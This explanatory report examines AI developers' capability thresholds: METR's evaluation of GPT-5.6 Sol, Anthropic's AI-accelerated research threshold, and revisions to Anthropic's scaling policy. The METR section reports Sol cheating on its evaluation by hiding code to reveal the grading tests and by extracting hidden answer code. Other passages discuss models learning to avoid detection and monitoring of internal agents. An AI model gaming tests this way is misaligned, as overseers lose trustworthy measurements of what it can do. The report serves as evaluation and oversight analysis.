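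A developer can apply safeguards as a precaution and determine later whether a model crossed the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. It kept testing, and 25 days later it announced that Astra had crossed it.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

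In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the estimated length of task that a model would complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then based its estimate on how consistently the model finished each one.

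The difficulty was that Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or accepted them as successes. Suppose a developer had promised to stop training once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours. No developer has made this promise, but it shows how much the scoring matters:

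| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Has the model reached the imagined 40-hour trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Given the same model behaviour, the developer could continue training under METR's usual rule but would have to stop under either of the other two.

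Each rule for scoring the attempts in which Sol cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and skill at finding hidden answers may itself matter for a cybersecurity threshold. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

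Whether the developer must stop also depends on how its promise treats the margin of error. If it had promised to stop unless the whole interval was below 40 hours, even the lowest estimate would be a borderline case, because its interval reaches 40. If it had promised to stop only when the whole interval was above 40, the 71-hour estimate would not require it to stop. A developer that promises a number without specifying how it will handle cheating or uncertainty can decide both after seeing the results.

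METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches roughly when it can fully automate AI research. This agreed with OpenAI's position, but METR relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress.

An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was easier to judge. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range would have been clearly below a 40-hour trigger.

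### Do the published results support the rule-outs?

AI Lab Watch argued in June 2025 that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support their claims that their models are safe. Its main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores that often looked high, then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 did well on all four biology tests that OpenAI reported, and matched or beat human experts on three of them. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain why it thought o3 was still below that threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

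The other two companies drew similar criticism. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous chemical and biological abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro and shared results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic had said of an earlier model that one of its biology tests was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous abilities. For Claude 4, it reported only that its models were below that test's threshold and did not mention the earlier warning.

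The companies' documents partly answer the criticism, although the two main ones were published before it. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its assessments allow for the possibility that testing doesn't draw out a model's full abilities, and that it bases its determinations on all the available evidence, not only test scores. Anthropic wrote in May that testing for dangerous abilities is "inherently challenging". Both points are fair, and they explain why a developer might reach the right conclusion even when the published evidence looks weak. But an outsider who has only the published evidence still can't check that conclusion.

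OpenAI's reporting has since improved. For the Critical biology tests, the Astra system card gives each cut-off, describes roughly how OpenAI chose it, and explains the flaws in two older tests. This answers the complaint that nobody could tell what result would worry the company. The card gives much less explanation of why a score of 0.60 on protein prediction would mean that a model could help design a pathogen. More generally, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard and recommended greater transparency where reporting was still limited.

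### What outside tests can add

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. If outside testers get much better performance from it than the developer did, they can overturn the developer's conclusion that the model is below a capability threshold. Meta, for example, reported poor results for one of its models on some cybersecurity tests. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set of tasks from 5 percent to 100 percent. AI Lab Watch thought the model still lacked dangerous abilities, so Meta had probably reached the right answer for a bad reason.

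A poor result from an outside tester proves much less than a strong one. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who can't get past the refusals doesn't learn what the model could do without them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also tests released models, but mostly on subjects such as mathematics and coding, which are only indirectly related to most thresholds.

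Outside tests also help compare companies. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cybersecurity abilities, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the two performed similarly on its cybersecurity tests, according to Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The tests include 95 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. The result casts doubt on the idea that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models in cybersecurity. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic was too cautious or OpenAI too relaxed, partly because the two models had different safeguards.

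Testers who get access before release can learn more. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual refusals, along with the model's unedited reasoning. For Astra, it gave a similar version to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio found that Astra set new highs on some tests and did worse than Sol on another. Astra also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading screening for dangerous DNA orders, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical. OpenAI published its summary of these results in its own system card.

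This access comes on the developer's terms. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides a model needs deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on companies for access and free use of their models. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR wrote that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

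*Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and how much access they had. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an outside tester who found nothing had a real chance of finding something. METR is unusually open about these details.

### When the company uses the model first

Most outside tests take place shortly before a release or after it. But developers often use their strongest models internally first, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. The danger that a model will speed up AI research or break out of its developer's control may arise during this internal use.

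OpenAI's framework covers some internal models, including AI agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, but it commits OpenAI to publishing results only for "major deployments". The company went further for Astra. It concluded that it could not rule out a crossing and announced this the next day, while staff were already using the model. OpenAI was still planning for government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, so the public had little evidence beyond the company's own announcement. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model.

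Even good access shortly before release may come too late to answer some questions. Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

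## Did Anthropic cross its threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026?

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined it met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

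METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and thinks the company may have crossed the threshold much earlier, plausibly by mid-July. In August, Anthropic told the public that it was still below the threshold.

### One threshold, three wordings

Anthropic worries about AI that accelerates AI research because it could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. In early February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed Anthropic's research threshold at the time. But Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

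Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a new one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It reworded the new threshold in April, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and had changed it again by July, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
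| 3.1, 2 April | Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration |
| 3.4, 8 July | As in 3.1, but the rate must also be double the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, and the trend must seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration |

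The February wording could mean that a model doubles how much researchers get done, or that it doubles how fast AI systems improve. A company could pass the first test long before the second, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere. Anthropic said in April that it had always meant the pace of improvement, and that the new wording did not significantly change the policy.

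A footnote in version 3.1 gives the example of a developer that, in a normal year, triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate of progress, the developer would make two years' progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold.

The April wording also lets Anthropic meet the threshold based only on what it expects to happen. The February threshold depended on what "a model" could do, but since April Anthropic has been able to consider the trend across all its models, including ones it has not built yet.

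The July wording made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose Anthropic's models would normally gain 10 points a year on some index without help from AI, but had once gained 13 points a year over three generations of models. The threshold would be 20 points a year under version 3.1 and 26 under version 3.4. The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report.

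### The February risk report

In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, too few answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative, which in such a small sample made the evidence look slightly more reassuring than it was.

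METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate the work. Anthropic's threshold covers such a speedup, so the report could have missed a crossing even if it was right that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near replacing researchers.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. Such evidence helps to judge a model already in use, but it arrives too late to help a company decide whether to release it.

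Anthropic had more evidence than it published. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied substantially on internal research tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shown METR some of this material during other work. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report, but recommended that Anthropic run better surveys and report more leading indicators, which show a change in pace before finished models do.

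### What Anthropic published in August, and what it left out

Anthropic stated that it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. The company published its second risk report on 14 August, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it covered events up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because models had saturated the company's best tests.

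In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

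Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat.

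Anthropic had reasons to think it was below the threshold. It suspected that its estimate was too high, and it was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 came mostly from causes other than AI. Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold. The second reason is weaker for July 2026 than for 2025, because the company also believed that its models had since been a key factor in keeping up the faster pace.

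METR published its own view on 5 November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because METR described the threshold as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

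The warning still reached the public late. METR's review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed. In that time Anthropic had finished training at least two more unreleased models, going by the training dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR conducted the review as part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic employees.

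According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, the data included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject well met METR often. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

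Most of METR's team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

This judgement drew partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, into a single score. Epoch AI's is called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own version, on which METR could also place unreleased models. Thomas explains the comparison with made-up numbers in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*: if models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, the pace has doubled.

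On the real data, the pace since October 2025 was about 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't establish whether Anthropic's pace had doubled or had barely changed.

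Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which does not rule out a doubling. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its estimate was 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Those models made it less likely that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then carried on at the old pace, which someone could still argue from the released models alone.

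### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but other causes were harder to exclude. According to Rodriguez's summary of METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR thought that such causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

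That figure is METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Staff also answered informal Slack polls by reacting with emoji. On average, those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive in October as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The April clarification made a large difference here. If the threshold had concerned researchers' productivity, these answers would have put Anthropic far past it, but the benchmark estimate for the pace of progress was still slightly under two.

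Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September, measures how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, a company could hand over a quarter of its work without improving its models any faster.

### Why 1.9 does not settle it

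METR's 1.9 is not directly comparable with the policy's factor of two, because the benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to specify and mark. Models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. If so, the index exaggerates the gain in overall capabilities that the threshold concerns.

The baselines also differ. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace before October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the pace without significant help from AI. If 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, as METR estimated, the other 20 percent would have happened anyway, so without AI the company would now be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace.

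| Anthropic's current pace compared with | Result | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pace before October 2025 | 1.9 | Not quite, though the confidence interval includes 2 |
| The pace it would have now without AI, if AI supplied 80 percent of the extra speed | About 1.6 | No |
| Its fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, if that was 20 percent faster than its pace before October 2025 | About 1.6 | No |

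The 20 percent in the last row is only an illustration, but the right baseline is uncertain. METR warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the years before the acceleration, which would make the later increase look larger. But if AI was already helping significantly before October 2025, the true baseline is lower than the one METR used and the acceleration is larger.

The rest of the test is also open to argument. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, and saw a significant risk that further progress could lead to even faster acceleration. This fits the April wording, which required only that the trend "could lead" to such acceleration, but the July wording requires that it "seems likely to". METR revised its understanding of the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident that it had found them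 all.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same assessment alongside the policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". This is reasonable if one accepts METR's overall judgement that the pace had about doubled, with most of the increase due to AI, and takes the earlier pace as the baseline. It was her own reading, and it concerned the autumn. She could be right about October even if the researchers who doubt that the threshold was crossed in July are also right.

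### Anthropic's reply and its determination

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not say whether Anthropic had met the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis, including where Anthropic stood against its policy.

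METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. That is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

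Zinner's comparison of Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission shows that the company's position was changing before the determination of 10 November. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

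The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not think it was close to replacing the company's research staff. The card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected progress, so they don't contradict each other.

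It makes sense to let expectations count because much of the evidence about research speed, such as the test scores of finished models, lags behind the research itself. A developer that waited for the scores to show a clear acceleration would add its safeguards after the faster research had already taken place.

But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of the redactions. The determination is still fairly credible, because a company about to sell shares has little to gain from falsely claiming to have met a safety threshold. That reasoning doesn't support Anthropic's earlier claim that it was below the threshold.

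### What the determination required

Version 3.4 lists Anthropic's planned responses to this threshold separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone.

In its own plan, Anthropic undertakes to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything";
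- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this in its risk reports, with at least one external review.

None of the five is a halt to training. The industry recommendations are much more demanding. They call for a strong argument that neither attackers backed by the most powerful states nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

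Anthropic had begun some of its own measures before November. In April, it reported launching the moonshot projects. In September, it said that a monitor checked every action by the AI agents on its most-used internal platform before the action took effect, and had blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. These self-reported figures cover only part of "eyes on everything". Rodriguez reads the policy as a plan to have the measures in place by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, which would make any unfinished ones overdue from 10 November.

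In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. The bar directly addresses the danger behind the threshold, but neither it nor the delay is among the five measures in Anthropic's plan.

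## How can outsiders tell whether a threshold or a promise was redefined?

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that its next model would have to meet. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. The company published the new text and noted the change in the policy's changelog. But it put the most important detail in a footnote, and readers have to compare the two versions to see what changed.

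A developer can change a commitment in at least six ways. The table gives an example of each from Anthropic's policy, which has the longest published history.

| Kind of change | Example | Can a reader find it by comparing versions? | Did Anthropic list it among its changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Version 3.0 covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Yes | No |
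| Different test | Version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that the model is far from the threshold | Yes, though the new tests may stay private | Yes |
| Weaker response | Version 2.2 stopped requiring protection against some employees | Yes | Yes, but without the key definition |
| Wider exception | Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards in many more situations because of a rival's conduct | Yes | No |
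| Duty turned into a recommendation | Version 3.0 moved protection against state hackers into its advice for the whole industry | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Same words read differently | Anthropic explained in April 2026 that its research threshold had always concerned the pace of AI progress | Only if the company writes its reading down | Yes, when it reworded the threshold |

Comparing texts works well for the first five. It can't detect a new interpretation of an unchanged sentence, or an edit to a confidential document such as Anthropic's list of worrying weapons capabilities.

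### A small change: versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Both versions list "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, with a footnote. Someone who compared only the main text would miss the change in the footnote.

In the footnote to version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

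Version 2.2 defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access, without mentioning skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Suppose an engineer with no special talent for espionage, working for no one else, requests a day's access to those systems and copies the weights. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to guard against him, but version 2.2 removed that requirement.

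Anthropic disclosed in the changelog that it was excluding "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" and that the earlier exclusion had been narrower. It did not define "sophisticated insiders" there, so someone who read only the changelog would probably think of highly skilled spies and could not tell how much the exclusion had grown.

Anthropic also gave two reasons. The danger behind its weapons threshold is that many people could use a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its refusals) was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also said few employees could steal the weights. The first reason is fair, but the second is weaker because one thief can pass a copy to any number of users.

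The texts show that Anthropic kept the trigger the same but reduced the response just before it fell due. The timing suggests Anthropic may have lowered the standard because it was about to miss it, but the texts don't show why. Whether Anthropic could have met the March wording in May depends on its internal access controls, which no outsider has described.

### A large change: versions 2.2 and 3.0

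Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. In a two-sentence changelog entry, Anthropic called the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and linked to an announcement. There, it explained at length why it was separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, but never used the word "pause". Readers had to compare the new policy with the previous one to see that Anthropic had removed its promise to pause training.

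That promise was narrower than its reputation suggests. It mattered only until Anthropic put its ASL-3 security in place in May 2025, so it had little effect by February 2026. The bigger loss was the general commitment at the front of version 2.2. Anthropic had promised there not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and this covered the higher thresholds that its models had yet to reach.

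Version 3.0 replaces it with promises to delay, but these depend on rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team. The table shows what each version required if Anthropic had such a model without strong enough safeguards.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Don't train or deploy it | Delay, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
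| All rivals with comparable models have strong safeguards | Don't train or deploy it | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A rival is about to have one, with weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals have | Don't train or deploy it | Use its best judgement |

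The last two rows are probably the most realistic. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to know which situation applied. Outsiders have even less information, and would need to know about several companies' unreleased models to tell whether a delay was due.

Anthropic's exception for rivals grew over three versions of its policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk. Version 3.0 made dependence on rivals the normal case. Williams and Freund say the company now starts from weaker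 safeguards that it might raise, whereas before it started from strong ones and might lower them.

None of the eleven entries in Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 mentions the wider exception. The company introduced them as "the most notable changes", so it didn't claim the list was complete. But sixteen months later, the argument about the pause promise depended on that exception.

Anthropic did not explain other changes in version 3.0. Williams and Freund noticed that the thresholds no longer included radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the section on cyber operations was gone. They guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these were likely to cause a catastrophe.

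Anthropic also changed the threshold for the most serious weapons. In version 2.2, a model reached it by substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Under version 3.0, the weapons must have the potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic lowered its planned response too. It had expected to need its undefined ASL-4 standards at this threshold, but now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses.

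A change to the baseline is less visible. Whether a model "significantly" helps a novice depends on what the novice could have done without it. In an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic specified a comparison with the online resources of 2023. Version 3.0 has no such date, though the wording around "significantly help" is otherwise almost the same. Suppose a novice had a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with the internet of 2023, has a 4 percent chance with the AI models now on sale, and would have a 5 percent chance with a new one. The new model would make success five times as likely as it was in 2023, but only a quarter more likely than it is today. Anthropic has not said that it uses today's baseline, but the new text does not rule it out.

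Anthropic also changed its rules for revising the policy. Version 2.2 required it to publish a new policy before the changes took effect, but Version 3.0 allows publication "prior to or on" the day they take effect, so critics may get no chance to object beforehand. It also dropped a promise to clarify ambiguous passages in the next update, which had been one of the few ways outsiders could learn how Anthropic interpreted the policy internally.

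Some of the new terms are stricter, and an honest comparison has to count them too. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Previously, the Trust was only consulted on such matters. The company also promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a published list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

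### Was the pause ever a promise?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). On the day it appeared, he defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP" and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments, and he held Anthropic responsible for that.

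He argued for the change on the grounds that good promises are hard to write in advance. Whether a pause by one company would help depends on the political climate and on how convincing the evidence of danger is, and he doubted that anyone could specify the right conditions beforehand. He saw no plausible way to secure models against state hackers in the time available, except by stopping development, perhaps for years. He expected that a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist while its rivals recruited and raised money.

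He also thought the old policy damaged the company's judgement. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the business, the people who decide are under pressure to argue that it hasn't. This is a serious concern for every framework in which a company's own finding would have heavy consequences for it. One remedy is to remove those consequences, and another is to have someone outside the company decide.

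Karnofsky responded to the objection that a promise means little if its author can revise it at any time. He said that he had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025 and that it took a year. He wanted revisions to face some friction, but less than this one did. Ideally, he wrote, people would judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

Here his view conflicts most directly with the reason for making commitments. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example also decides on the merits once people have built houses there. If a company reconsiders a promise on its merits whenever circumstances change, the promise is only a forecast of what the company will want to do. The forecast may be honest, but regulators and recruits who took it for a constraint have less assurance than they thought.

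In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that many people took the policy for a constraint because Anthropic's staff told them to. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments later. Some said they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent.

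Nobody else can check those private conversations, but one public exchange supports the accounts of them. Someone had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the critic must not have read it and quoted a passage from the 2023 version, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back their release, if its safety procedures fell behind. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been describing where the policy drew its lines and had never said that those lines would not change.

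Both sides are partly right. The policy always included a procedure for amending it, and after October 2024 it included a broad exception for rivals' conduct. But Karnofsky's description of the old commitments as "implied" is too weak for a text that contained the words "we commit to pause". Outsiders can use the versions to establish what Anthropic wrote, but not what its employees believed or told people in private, which was what much of the anger was about.

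Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable from the start, but he also thought a company that breaks a promise should still answer for it. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He also gave the company credit for its candour: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later."

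Mowshowitz concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". This goes too far, since a duty to publish a risk report every three to six months is a commitment, and outsiders can check whether the reports appear on time. But it fairly describes what Anthropic has said it would do with a dangerous model when a rival was close behind. Mowshowitz promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November may test that promise, although Mowshowitz did not define "extended".

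Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but became more favourable. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise and explain why.

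They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they did not feel they had lost much. But they still saw drawbacks in the weaker commitments. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A risk report in which the company admits to high risk and proceeds anyway will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

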